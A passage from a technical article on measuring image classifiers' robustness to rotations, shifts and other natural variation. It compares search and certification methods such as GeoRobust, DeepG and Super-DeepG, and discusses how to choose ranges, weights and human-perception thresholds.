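On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps found slightly fewer failures than a single random draw. Ten random draws found more failures than the gradient search on all three datasets, with a fraction of the computation. However, 47% of the MNIST pictures passed all ten draws but failed somewhere on the grid.

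The gradient search fails because of the shape of the loss surface. If the loss is plotted as height against angle and shift, a gradient search climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top. Earlier work had found that the hilltops in norm balls are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. When Engstrom's team plotted the loss for rotations and shifts, they found many low hilltops where the classifier still gives the right answer. A search that reaches one of these stops there, even if a failure lies a few degrees further on. The MNIST surfaces had fewer hills but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

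The angles at which a classifier fails on a single ImageNet photograph also tend to fall into several separate ranges, so correct answers at 5 and 15 degrees do not show that the classifier will be correct at 10.

The ImageNet network mislabelled 36.61% of random variants. If it failed on that share of every image's variants, the miss formula implies that it would label all ten random variants correctly for only about 1% of images ($0.6339^{10} \approx 0.01$). The actual figure was 47.83%. Many images must therefore have few or no failing variants, while others fail over much of the range. This fits the finding that weak points are a distinct minority in some datasets, and explains why a few random draws catch so many failures.

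### GeoRobust

A search can use earlier results without following gradients. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a program that searches for the variant with the lowest margin using only the classifier's outputs. It tests promising parts of the range more heavily but keeps returning to the rest. The margin is the score gap from multilevel splitting with the sign reversed, so a negative margin means the label is wrong.

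GeoRobust treats the range of variants as a box and measures the margin at its centre. It cuts the box into thirds along each side and measures the margin at the new centres. It then chooses which boxes to cut further, favouring those with a low margin and those that are still large, since a large box may contain points with a much lower margin than its centre. It eventually cuts every box, so the search cannot stay stuck at a local minimum.

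The guarantee rests on Lipschitz continuity, which means that there is a limit $K$ on how fast the margin can change as the parameters change. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the lowest margin found is within

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

of the true minimum. With three parameters, halving this distance takes eight times as many rounds. Nobody usually knows $K$ for a large network, so the evaluator can't tell from the formula when to stop.

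To give an answer earlier, GeoRobust estimates how low the margin could still go. It assumes that the margin within the best box falls no faster than the steepest slope measured so far between tested points. If the estimate stays above zero, Wang, Xu and colleagues count the image as verified. "Verified" is too strong, because the true steepest slope may be greater, and the estimate would then miss a narrow dip between tested points. The estimate also depends on the program having found the right box.

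The estimates look accurate when there is a single parameter. For a CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 30 degrees, GeoRobust and a dense grid search both gave 66.4%, although a grid search cannot prove that figure correct. GeoRobust took between 2.4 and 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the number of parameters.

With rotation, shifts and changes of size combined, the upper and lower figures for 18 ImageNet classifiers were often far apart. Swin, a vision transformer, scored 34.6% on the worst variants that the program found, but only 13.2% of the images counted as verified. For Inception v3, an older convolutional network, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. Inception v3's figures both fall between Swin's, so the test can't show which network has the higher true worst-case accuracy.

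### How certification covers a whole range

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the right label for every parameter value in a continuous range. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard method, implemented in a program called DeepG. DeepG takes an image, a range and the complete network, including all its internal values, and returns either "certified" or no conclusion.

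DeepG first bounds the values each pixel can take as the image rotates, by looking for two straight lines, one below and one above the pixel's value at every angle in the range. It finds the lower line in three steps, which the paper illustrates with one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by 0 to 45 degrees.

1. The program samples a few angles and fits a line under the values. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The closest line that stays on or below all five points is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle.

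2. Between the samples, the brightness may dip below this line. The program bounds the largest dip by using a limit $L$ on how fast the gap $r$ between the brightness and the line can change. In an interval of width $w$ with midpoint $m$, no point is more than $w/2$ from $m$, so

$$r(\varphi) \ge r(m) - \frac{L\,w}{2}$$

The program keeps halving the intervals that might contain the largest dip until the uncertainty is small. In the example, it gets 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

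3. It lowers the line by the sum of the two. The result, $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, is below the pixel's brightness at every angle in the range, including all those that the program never tried.

DeepG gives a guarantee because its limit $L$ depends only on the rotation and the interpolation. Both have known formulas, which DeepG uses to calculate a safe value of $L$. GeoRobust gives only an estimate because its slope also depends on the whole network, and the program estimates that slope from the points it has tested.

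A separate program, called a verifier, then takes the lines for all pixels and calculates bounds on the output of each network layer in turn. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The lines enclose every rotated image, but they also enclose many images that no rotation produces. A proof may fail because the classifier gets a real variant wrong, because it gets only these extra images wrong, or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while an incomplete search gives an upper bound.

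Balunović and colleagues report both bounds as shares of the unaltered images that the network labels correctly. For CIFAR-10 pictures rotated by up to 10 degrees, trying 100 random variants per image found failures for 10.8% of the images, and DeepG certified 87.8%. The remaining 1.4% were undecided, meaning that a failing variant might or might not exist. For MNIST digits with small combined changes in size, angle, contrast and brightness, the random search found no failures, but DeepG certified only 34%, which left 66% undecided.

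Sloped lines certified 87.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 28.4% for a simple minimum and maximum for each pixel. The simpler bounds do not require all pixels to turn by the same angle, so they include images in which one pixel has turned by 2 degrees and its neighbour by 9.

For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier took 528 seconds per image to complete its proof for a small ResNet and 1,652 seconds for a ResNet-18. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 61 days for the small ResNet and 191 days for the ResNet-18.

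A certificate also depends on the verification software being correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with deliberately hidden failures and exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The proof also covers only the images that the formula describes, with its specific interpolation and border fill.

### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Later work has made the proofs faster and the bounds tighter. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses simple pixel bounds on a GPU, which makes verification fast enough for whole test sets, and trains networks to work well with those bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel's values with several line segments instead of one. The segments follow a curved path more closely but need a slower verifier.

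*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a program that keeps DeepG's single lines but removes its slow searches. Super-DeepG finds the best line through the samples with a direct formula. It then checks a fixed set of small intervals all at once, instead of splitting them one after another, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels in parallel. In a test on CIFAR-10, the network labelled 74% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and both programs certified 65% of all the test pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees. DeepG took 2,389.70 seconds per picture and Super-DeepG took 7.58. Some of the difference comes from the hardware, since DeepG cannot use a graphics processor and ran on an older machine.

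A faster program can also certify more pictures, because it has time to divide the range into smaller pieces and prove each one separately. A pixel's value is closer to a straight line over a smaller piece, so the bounds are tighter. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the pictures with pieces of 6 degrees and 98% with pieces of 1 degree. The network labelled 98% of the unaltered pictures correctly, so the 1-degree pieces left no images undecided.

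Larger pictures are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Cohen and colleagues tested an existing benchmark network with 59% standard accuracy and no special training for geometric changes. They certified 18% of the pictures for rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.73 seconds per picture. The network's true worst-case accuracy for these rotations is between 18% and 59%.

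*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended certification from rotated image files to moving cameras. When a camera moves, its view of a flat object such as a road sign changes according to an exact formula called a homography. A program can use this formula to calculate pixel bounds as before. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for any scene, because near and far objects do not shift relative to each other. The method does not account for objects that come into view from behind others, and it still has to fill in whatever lay outside the original frame.

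The share of images that Durand and colleagues could certify falls quickly as the range of variation grows. When the camera turned sideways, they certified 76% of MNIST pictures for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. For a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, they certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. They read these results as limited robustness. They may be right, but a missing certificate doesn't prove that the classifier fails on any variant of the image. Searching for failing variants would show how many of the uncertified images the classifier can actually get wrong.

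As of 2026, evaluators can get proofs for fairly small networks but only good estimates for large ImageNet networks. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents H²V, which handles networks up to ResNet-152 as well as vision transformers. H²V runs a single curve through the whole parameter range, so it can search along that curve instead of over several parameters at once. Like GeoRobust, it estimates from its own tests how fast the result can change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search may settle on the wrong minimum and report a network as robust when it isn't. They give conditions under which this cannot happen, and they found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks, including *SoundnessBench*. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless class the method as unsound, meaning that its finding that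 a network is robust is not a proof.

### When to use a worst case and when an average

The worst case is the right figure in security, where an attacker picks the variant, and also when one failure does serious harm or when a variant persists. For example, if an installer mounts a camera at a tilt of 7 degrees and the classifier fails on a certain sign at that angle, the camera will misread the sign every day. Neighbour accuracy describes a whole fleet of cameras at different tilts, so it can be high even when one camera keeps failing.

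An average suits a system that receives a new variant each time and can tolerate some errors, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs. The standard CIFAR-10 network in the table labels 60.93% of random variants correctly, which is poor but far better than its worst-case accuracy of 2.80% would suggest for that job. If the weights are realistic, the owner can use the average to estimate how many photographs will end up in the wrong album. More samples also make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it, whereas more searching can only lower a worst-case figure.

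Two worst-case figures are comparable only if the same search produced them with the same effort. For a safety decision, it is more useful to report both the share of images with a certificate and the share that survived the strongest search available. If the two are close, as they were for DeepG's CIFAR-10 rotations, the evaluator knows the worst case almost exactly. A wide gap means that most of the uncertainty is about the test, so a better search or a tighter proof may change the verdict on the same classifier.

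## Setting the range and the weights

Engstrom's team limited rotations to 30 degrees and drew every angle within that limit equally often, but both choices are conventions. To justify such choices better, an evaluator has to find out how much an image can be altered before the right answer changes, and how often each amount of alteration occurs in use.

### When the right answer changes

Whether a variant keeps its label depends on the classifier's task. The upside-down 6 mentioned earlier becomes a 9, but an upside-down bird is still a bird. Mirroring the bird also keeps its label, but mirroring a road sign for a left bend turns it into a sign for a right bend. For a network that steers a car, even a sideways shift can change the correct steering angle, because moving the picture to the right puts the road further to the right of where the car is heading. Zhong's team did not have this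 problem in their driving tests, because artificial rain and fog don't move the road.

Some variants change the correct answer. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 342 short character strings that are readable both upright and upside down. The best of their nine models read 99.4% of the upside-down strings correctly. A robustness test that kept the original string as the label would count many of these correct readings as errors.

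An evaluator can still use such variants if the label changes in a known way. With $g(y; c)$ as the right answer after a transformation with parameter $c$, the classifier passes when

$$f(T(x; c)) = g(y; c)$$

If the task is to name a bird, $g(y; c)$ is $y$ at every angle. But if the task is to say which way is up, every turn changes the answer. For example, if a picture already lies at 90 degrees, turning it by another 90 changes the answer to 180.

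*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general-purpose AI models can tell how far a photograph has been rotated. The models had to choose between 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counter-clockwise, so guessing would give 25%. On a set of 50 photographs, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly identified all the upright pictures and 81% of the upside-down ones, but only 41% of those at 90 degrees and 59% of those at 270. People got between 97% and 99% right at every angle. The human figures are slightly inflated because the team discarded pictures that at least two of its three human judges got wrong, but this can hardly explain the 58-point gap at 90 degrees.

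The team also improved the answers by using the fact that turning a picture changes its correct label by a known amount. They turned each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked the model about all four copies, subtracted the added turn from each answer and took the most common result. This raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 21% to 86% for pictures at 270 degrees.

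### Recognising an object and recognising its rotation

A model that cannot tell how far a picture has been rotated may still recognise everything in it. Qiu and colleagues, whose results for two models appeared earlier, tested six models on naming objects and detecting rotation. All six named the object correctly in every pair of photographs. When asked whether one photograph could be a rotation of the other, they were right between 50.25% and 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored lowest. It answered "no" to nearly every pair, including 99.5% of the real rotations. This model would pass a test of naming objects in rotated photographs, but it would be useless for finding photographs that need straightening.

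Recognising a rotation is harder when a picture has fewer clues to its content. GPT-5.2 was 74% accurate on single printed letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, compared with 99.5% on photographs. Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still. When Wang's team showed models only the original string and asked how it would read after a 180-degree rotation, the best model was right 6% of the time.

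In classifier evaluation, robustness concerns only the naming task. A model with low scores on the other two tasks may still label tilted objects correctly, and a high naming score does not show that it can identify which way is up.

### How much change people tolerate

For blur, frost and similar changes, the range should end roughly where people stop recognising the object. Hu and colleagues, whose eight transformations were mentioned earlier with the CV-HAZOP checklist, measured this limit in experiments with about 2,000 people.

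They first needed a common scale, because the settings of a transformation don't show how much harder a picture is to recognise. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, and brightening an already bright one by the same amount can make it disappear. The team therefore used two existing measures of image quality. One, VSNR, detects whether a change is visible at all. The other, VIF, estimates how much of the visual information in the original is left, with 1 for perfect quality and values above 1 for an improvement. The visual change between an image $x$ and its variant $x'$ is

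$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x') > 1 \\ 1 - \mathrm{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team then made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures for each transformation, choosing the settings at random. Participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and decided whether the picture showed a car. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The ImageNet experiment produced 80,000 answers, half of them for unaltered pictures.

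Finally, the team sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for two thresholds beyond which people did significantly worse. Beyond the first, people are less accurate than they are on the originals. Beyond the second, their answers for the altered picture match their answers for the original less often than they do for barely altered pictures.

| Transformation | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
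|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

Each threshold becomes a requirement for classifiers. When frost is added to ImageNet pictures, a classifier's accuracy should not drop for visual changes up to 0.84, and for changes up to 0.91 its answers should stay as consistent as they are for barely altered pictures.

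The thresholds are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. For brightness, the paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86, but its table gives 0.87 for both. For contrast, the accuracy threshold is far above the other one on ImageNet but below it on CIFAR-10, which is hard to explain by how human vision works. However, the ImageNet curves stayed about the same when the team used only 60% of the pictures.

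The thresholds also apply only to similar pictures and the same task. The lower values for CIFAR-10 make sense because its tiny pictures are already blurry, and Hu's team warn against applying one kind of image's threshold to another. The task matters because deciding whether a picture shows a car is easy. People who had to name the model of the car would need a clearer picture, so their thresholds would be lower.

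Even so, measured limits are better than arbitrary ones. The ImageNet-C benchmark includes brightness changes stronger than people can tolerate, so it penalises classifiers for getting pictures wrong that people can't reliably recognise either. Its noise, defocus blur and frost stop short of what people can tolerate, so it leaves out pictures that a classifier ought to get right.

### The tests of 13 models

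Hu's team then tested 13 image classifiers against these requirements. For each one, they drew 200 batches of 50 images, altered the images at random within the human range, and compared the classifier's results on the altered and original images. Passing required 95% confidence that the classifier's performance did not drop, and none of the 13 passed.

This result is less damning than it sounds. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, the estimated drop in accuracy was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper limit for the drop is then

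$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 \approx 1.45$$

and since this is above zero, ResNet50 fails. A classifier whose accuracy does not drop at all would also fail this test at least 19 times out of 20, because its estimated drop is about as likely to be slightly above zero as slightly below. To pass reliably, a classifier would have to do better on altered pictures than on the originals. An evaluator could fix this by allowing a small drop, such as one percentage point, and testing whether the true drop is smaller.

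The sizes of the drops are more informative than the verdicts. The classifiers lost between 0.1 and about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, and between 0.8 and 8 points on CIFAR-10. The choice of range also changed the classifiers' ranking. Under JPEG compression, the network that ranked first of seven on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark ranked fifth when the test covered the human range.

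### Why rotation needs different evidence

The visual-change score can't justify any range of rotation angles, including 30 degrees. VIF applies to changes that weaken the picture locally or add noise, which is roughly what blur, frost and poor light do. But a rotation moves the content, so a visual-change score that compares the two pictures place by place will be high. Shifting fine stripes by one pixel produces the greatest possible pixel distance for the same reason.

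Çağlar and Temizel (2026), in *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance*, found such a mismatch in satellite pictures. They rotated the pictures by up to 45 degrees, with small shifts and changes of size, and asked people whether two pictures showed the same scene. People were right 94.05% of the time, compared with 97.13% for unaltered pairs, a difference that could be due to chance with about 250 and 170 trials. Added noise reduced their accuracy to 79.20%. Yet rotation and noise were both among the changes that most worsened the automatic quality scores. The experiment is weak evidence about everyday photographs, because satellite pictures have no natural upright position and the participants could compare the two pictures directly.

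Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for everyday objects in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rotated 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object at random around all three axes and showed the pictures to 24 people, who chose between two names for each object. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

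| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognised objects in almost any pose, so the networks' errors count as real failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, though, since the team chose nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the five networks averaged 80%, compared with scores between 91.1% and 100% when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright.

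The time limit matters when an evaluator uses human performance to set a range. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur in which the time people needed to recognise an everyday object grew in proportion to its angle from upright. The range therefore widens with viewing time until it covers every angle. Hu's team chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair. But the question here is whether the label is still correct, and a person who needs two seconds to recognise an upside-down kettle is still sure what it is.

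For most objects, human recognition puts no useful limit on rotation. Exceptions include digits, arrows and a few objects, such as a jellyfish and a parachute, that Ollikka's team found were hard for people to identify after a turn within the picture plane. For the rest, the limit has to come from the other condition for a natural variant, that it could arise in use. A fixed doorbell camera will hardly ever tilt by 30 degrees, but a phone in someone's hand may turn by 90.

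### Invalid variants

A range that is too wide includes invalid variants, which no longer show the original class or don't show anything recognisable. Even a few of them can make up a large part of the reported failures. Suppose 2% of the variants in a range now belong to a different class, and the classifier labels all of these correctly, along with 95% of the rest. An evaluator who still uses the original labels will count 6.9% of all variants as failures, although 29% of those are correct answers.

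In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) studied this problem by asking 220 people to label images from five programs that generate test images automatically. They distinguished validity from label preservation. An image is valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's list, and it preserves its label if that label is the original one. For example, a 5 that has turned into a clear 6 is valid but does not preserve its label.

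All the images in the study had supposedly made a classifier fail. People judged most of the house-number images valid, but on average only 38% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. The other 62% were not proven failures, because the classifier was wrong only when judged against a label that no longer applied. One program, Sinvad, produced house numbers that were 90% valid, but only 9% of the valid ones kept their label. Sinvad changes images through a generative network, which has learned to produce new pictures, and a small step inside such a network can turn one convincing digit into another.

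Automatic filters do not solve the problem. Riccio and Tonella tested two that measure how much an image resembles the classifier's training data, and the filters matched human judgements of validity 78% of the time. They can't detect a changed label, because a convincing 6 resembles the training data as much as a convincing 5 does. Four years later, *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) tested a newer filter that checks whether the original object is still there. It matched human judgements on 521 of 699 generated images (75%), rejected 99 that contained the object and accepted 79 that did not.

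The generator's settings also affect how many variants are valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted 44% of generated handwritten digits at one setting and 80% at another, which kept the digits closer to typical examples. Each sample contained only about 25 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Keeping digits closer to typical examples also excludes unusual ones that are still legible, just as a narrow range of angles excludes tilted birds.

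Many variants fall between valid and invalid. For *CNS-Bench* (2025), people sorted generated pictures with increasing amounts of snow into three groups, "class", "partly class" and "not class". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports the share of images people marked "Unsure" as a separate measure of ambiguity. An evaluator can use such answers to compute the score with and without the doubtful variants. If the two scores are close, the exact limit of the range does not matter much.

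### Uniform and realistic weights

Once the range is fixed, the weights can still change an average by as much as a better network would. Suppose classifier A labels 90% of variants correctly when the tilt is at most 10 degrees and 60% when it is between 10 and 30 degrees. If $w$ is the share of variants within 10 degrees, its average is

$$0.9\,w + 0.6\,(1 - w) = 0.6 + 0.3\,w$$

Under uniform weights, a third of the variants are within 10 degrees, so the average is 70%. If real tilts instead follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, about 95% of variants are within 10 degrees, and the average is about 89%.

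Weights can also change which classifier looks better. Classifier B gets 85% of variants right when the tilt is within 10 degrees and 70% when it is larger. The table compares the two classifiers under four sets of weights, leaving out tilts above 30 degrees.

| Weights | Share within 10 degrees | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Normal, 15 degrees | 52% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
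| Normal, 10 degrees | 68% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Normal, 5 degrees | 95% | 88.6% | 84.3% |

Classifier A is the better choice if more than two thirds of the variants are within 10 degrees. A buyer therefore needs to know only whether the real share is above or below two thirds, which is much easier to find out than the full distribution.

Uniform weights make the average depend heavily on the range. If the evaluator of classifier A stops at 15 degrees instead of 30, two thirds of the variants are within 10 degrees and the average rises from 70% to 80%. With the 5-degree normal distribution, the same change in range moves the average by less than 0.1 points, because tilts above 15 degrees are rare. An evaluator who uses realistic weights can therefore choose a wide range without changing the average much.

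Hu's team drew each transformation's settings uniformly, but equal steps in a setting do not produce equal visual changes, so some degrees of visual change came up more often than others. They acknowledge that uniform weights may not fit every use, and give the example of heavy snow, which matters less for cars in the tropics.

### Photographers' habits

A large collection of photographs can provide weights for an object's position, but these weights will reflect photographers' habits. Azulay and Weiss, for example, found centred close-ups of terriers in ImageNet. Weights taken from ImageNet would therefore suit an app for people's own photographs much better than a security camera, where nobody frames each shot.

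The bias also affects how sensitive a network is to shifts. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each of 1,000 test pictures was by comparing it with the ten most similar pictures in the training set. They then moved the crop of each picture by one pixel. The network's label almost never changed for the most typical pictures, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, such as a dog in the distance among other objects. Three networks showed this pattern, which is consistent with their having learned to ignore shifts only in the kind of picture that photographers usually take.

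An evaluator needs realistic weights for the original pictures as well as for their variants. As a simplified example, suppose a one-pixel shift never changes a network's label for typical pictures but changes it for 30% of atypical ones. If a tenth of the test pictures are atypical, the shift changes 3% of the labels. If the same network is used on a security camera and half of the camera's pictures are atypical, the same shift changes 15% of them.

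The 5-degree spread in the example above is only an illustration. Azulay and Weiss did not measure camera tilt, and neither Engstrom's team nor Zhong's based their angles on measured tilts. Camera owners could measure it, since phones and many vehicles contain sensors that record which way is down. They would have to allow for the tilt already present in the test photographs. If tilt has a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the photographs and 5 degrees in the real camera, the evaluator should add random rotations with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, because the variances of independent tilts add ($3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$).

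### Operational profiles

In software engineering, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Zhao traces the idea to a 1993 article by Musa on software reliability. Zhao recommends taking the weights from the operational profile and the range from the whole system's specifications. For example, if a doorbell's specification requires the bracket to hold the camera within 5 degrees of level, that limit sets the range of tilts to test, and measurements on installed doorbells can supply the weights.

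With a profile for both the original pictures and their variants, the evaluator can calculate one figure for the expected use:

$$R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim D}\big[\, R_{\text{avg}}(x, y) \,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of pictures that the camera will take, and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average robustness defined at the start, with weights from the profile. Zhao's version compares each answer with the classifier's own answer for the original picture instead of with the correct label. In practice, engineers can divide the possible inputs into groups, such as day and night or near and far, estimate from data how often each group occurs, and test within each group.

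The acceptable failure rate depends on the system around the classifier. A failure rate of 1% means one mistake every five days for a doorbell that takes 20 pictures a day, but about one every three seconds for a car camera that takes 30 pictures a second. The car's software can catch many of these mistakes by comparing successive pictures, unless the classifier gets them all wrong for the same reason. Zhao notes that there is still no general method for deriving a whole system's reliability from its classifier's robustness, and that engineers have to work it out case by case.

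The operational profile is often unknown, because the product is new or customers will use it in unexpected ways. The evaluator can still report accuracy separately for each band of the range. Classifier A's accuracy is 90% up to 10 degrees and 60% from 10 to 30. If accuracy is constant within each band, the average must lie between these two figures, whatever the weights. Narrower bands make this assumption more likely to hold but need more variants, since each band has its own sampling error. A customer who later measures the tilt of 200 installed cameras can weight the published figures by the share of cameras in each band to get their average accuracy without running the classifier again.

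## What scores on rotated and shifted images say about other variation

If an evaluator reports a separate score for each range of tilt, customers can reweight the scores to match their own images. But if the evaluator tested only rotations and shifts, the scores don't measure how well a classifier handles rain, glare or a dirty lens. Omitting these variants affects worst-case scores and averages differently. The omission would matter less if classifiers that handle one kind of change well also handled the others well, but large comparisons of networks suggest that they often don't.

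### Omitted variants and the worst case

If every variant in the proxy neighbourhood is natural, the exact worst-case accuracy on the proxy can overestimate worst-case accuracy on the whole natural neighbourhood but never underestimate it, because a classifier that gets every variant in the proxy right may still fail on an omitted one. An incomplete search of the proxy can raise the estimate further.

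A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If every variant on the grid used by Engstrom and colleagues is natural, the standard CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy across all natural variants is at most 2.80%, its score on that grid. If it had scored 95% on the same grid, its worst-case accuracy across all natural variants could be anywhere from 0 to 95%.

The argument breaks down if the proxy contains images that could not occur in use, such as pictures with black triangular corners. A network that fails only because of the corners gets a score that is too low, so the limit no longer holds.

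The same team's ImageNet results show how much omitting one family of variants can matter. The standard network's worst-case accuracy was 60.42% for shifts alone and 44.98% for rotations alone. These two figures imply that between 5.40% and 44.98% of the images pass both tests, because between 55.02% and 94.60% (55.02% + 39.58%) fail at least one. Variants that are both rotated and shifted can cause further failures, and the measured accuracy on the whole grid of rotations and shifts was 31.42%.

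### Omitted variants and the average

An average can err in either direction. Let $w$ be the share of natural variation that the tested family accounts for, $A$ the classifier's accuracy on that family and $B$ its accuracy on everything else. The full average is

$$R = wA + (1-w)B$$

and an evaluator who reports $A$ instead is off by

$$A - R = (1-w)(A - B)$$

The reported figure is too high if the classifier does better on the tested family than on the rest, and too low if it does worse. Sampling more rotations makes $A$ more precise but doesn't reduce this error.

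If nothing is known about $B$, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the full average lies between $wA$ and $wA + 1 - w$. If $A$ is 90%, the full average is between 81% and 91% when the tested family makes up nine tenths of the variation, and between 45% and 95% when it makes up half.

Omitting some kinds of variation from a test can also make the worse classifier look better. For example, an evaluator might compare two classifiers only on rotations, when rotations make up half of the variation in use.

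| Classifier | Rotations | Everything else | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| D | 75% | 72% | 73.5% |

C scores 15 points higher than D in a test on rotations, but D performs better in use. C would be better overall only if rotations made up more than about 59% of the variation.

### Six groups of image changes

Such reversals would be rare if the same networks did well on every kind of change. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) examined this in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, using 40 synthetic changes, including rotations, noise and loss of contrast. They first measured the overlap between each pair of changes, meaning how much training a network on one helps it with the other.

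For a pair $c_1$ and $c_2$, the team compared three copies of a ResNet-18. The standard copy $s$ learned from unaltered pictures, $m_1$ from pictures altered with $c_1$, and $m_2$ from pictures altered with $c_2$. Let $R_c^m$ be network $m$'s accuracy on pictures altered with $c$, divided by its accuracy on unaltered ones. The overlap score is

$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{s}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

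Each fraction is the gain from training on the other change divided by the gain from training on the tested change. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred pictures, training on blur raises this to 90%, and training on rotations raises it to 55%. The first fraction is then 5/40, or 0.125. If the fraction for rotated pictures is 0.1, the overlap score is about 0.11. A score of 1 would mean that training on either change helps with the other as much as training on that other change directly.

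The team then grouped changes whose overlap scores followed a similar pattern, and increased the number of groups until the patterns within a group had an average correlation above 0.5. Five of the six resulting groups have a clear theme: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture, which the team expects would split if the list of changes were longer.

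To check the groups, the team measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each of the 40 changes. Across the networks, losses under two changes from the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for changes from different groups. How well a network handles shifts therefore partly predicts how well it handles other spatial changes, but on average it barely predicts how well it handles blur or poor light. The 0.10 is an average over all pairs of groups, so the link between spatial changes and any one group may be stronger or weaker.

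### Covering more groups

Laugros and colleagues also used five existing test sets to look for the selections of synthetic changes that best predict losses on unaltered images. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the other two sets contain artworks and sketches. All five contain different pictures rather than variants of the same picture, so they provide only indirect evidence about natural neighbourhoods.

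The team drew 1,000 random selections of changes for each row of the table. The last column gives the average correlation between networks' losses on the selected changes and their losses on the five test sets.

| Changes selected | Groups covered | Changes per group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.716 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 0.720 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.740 |
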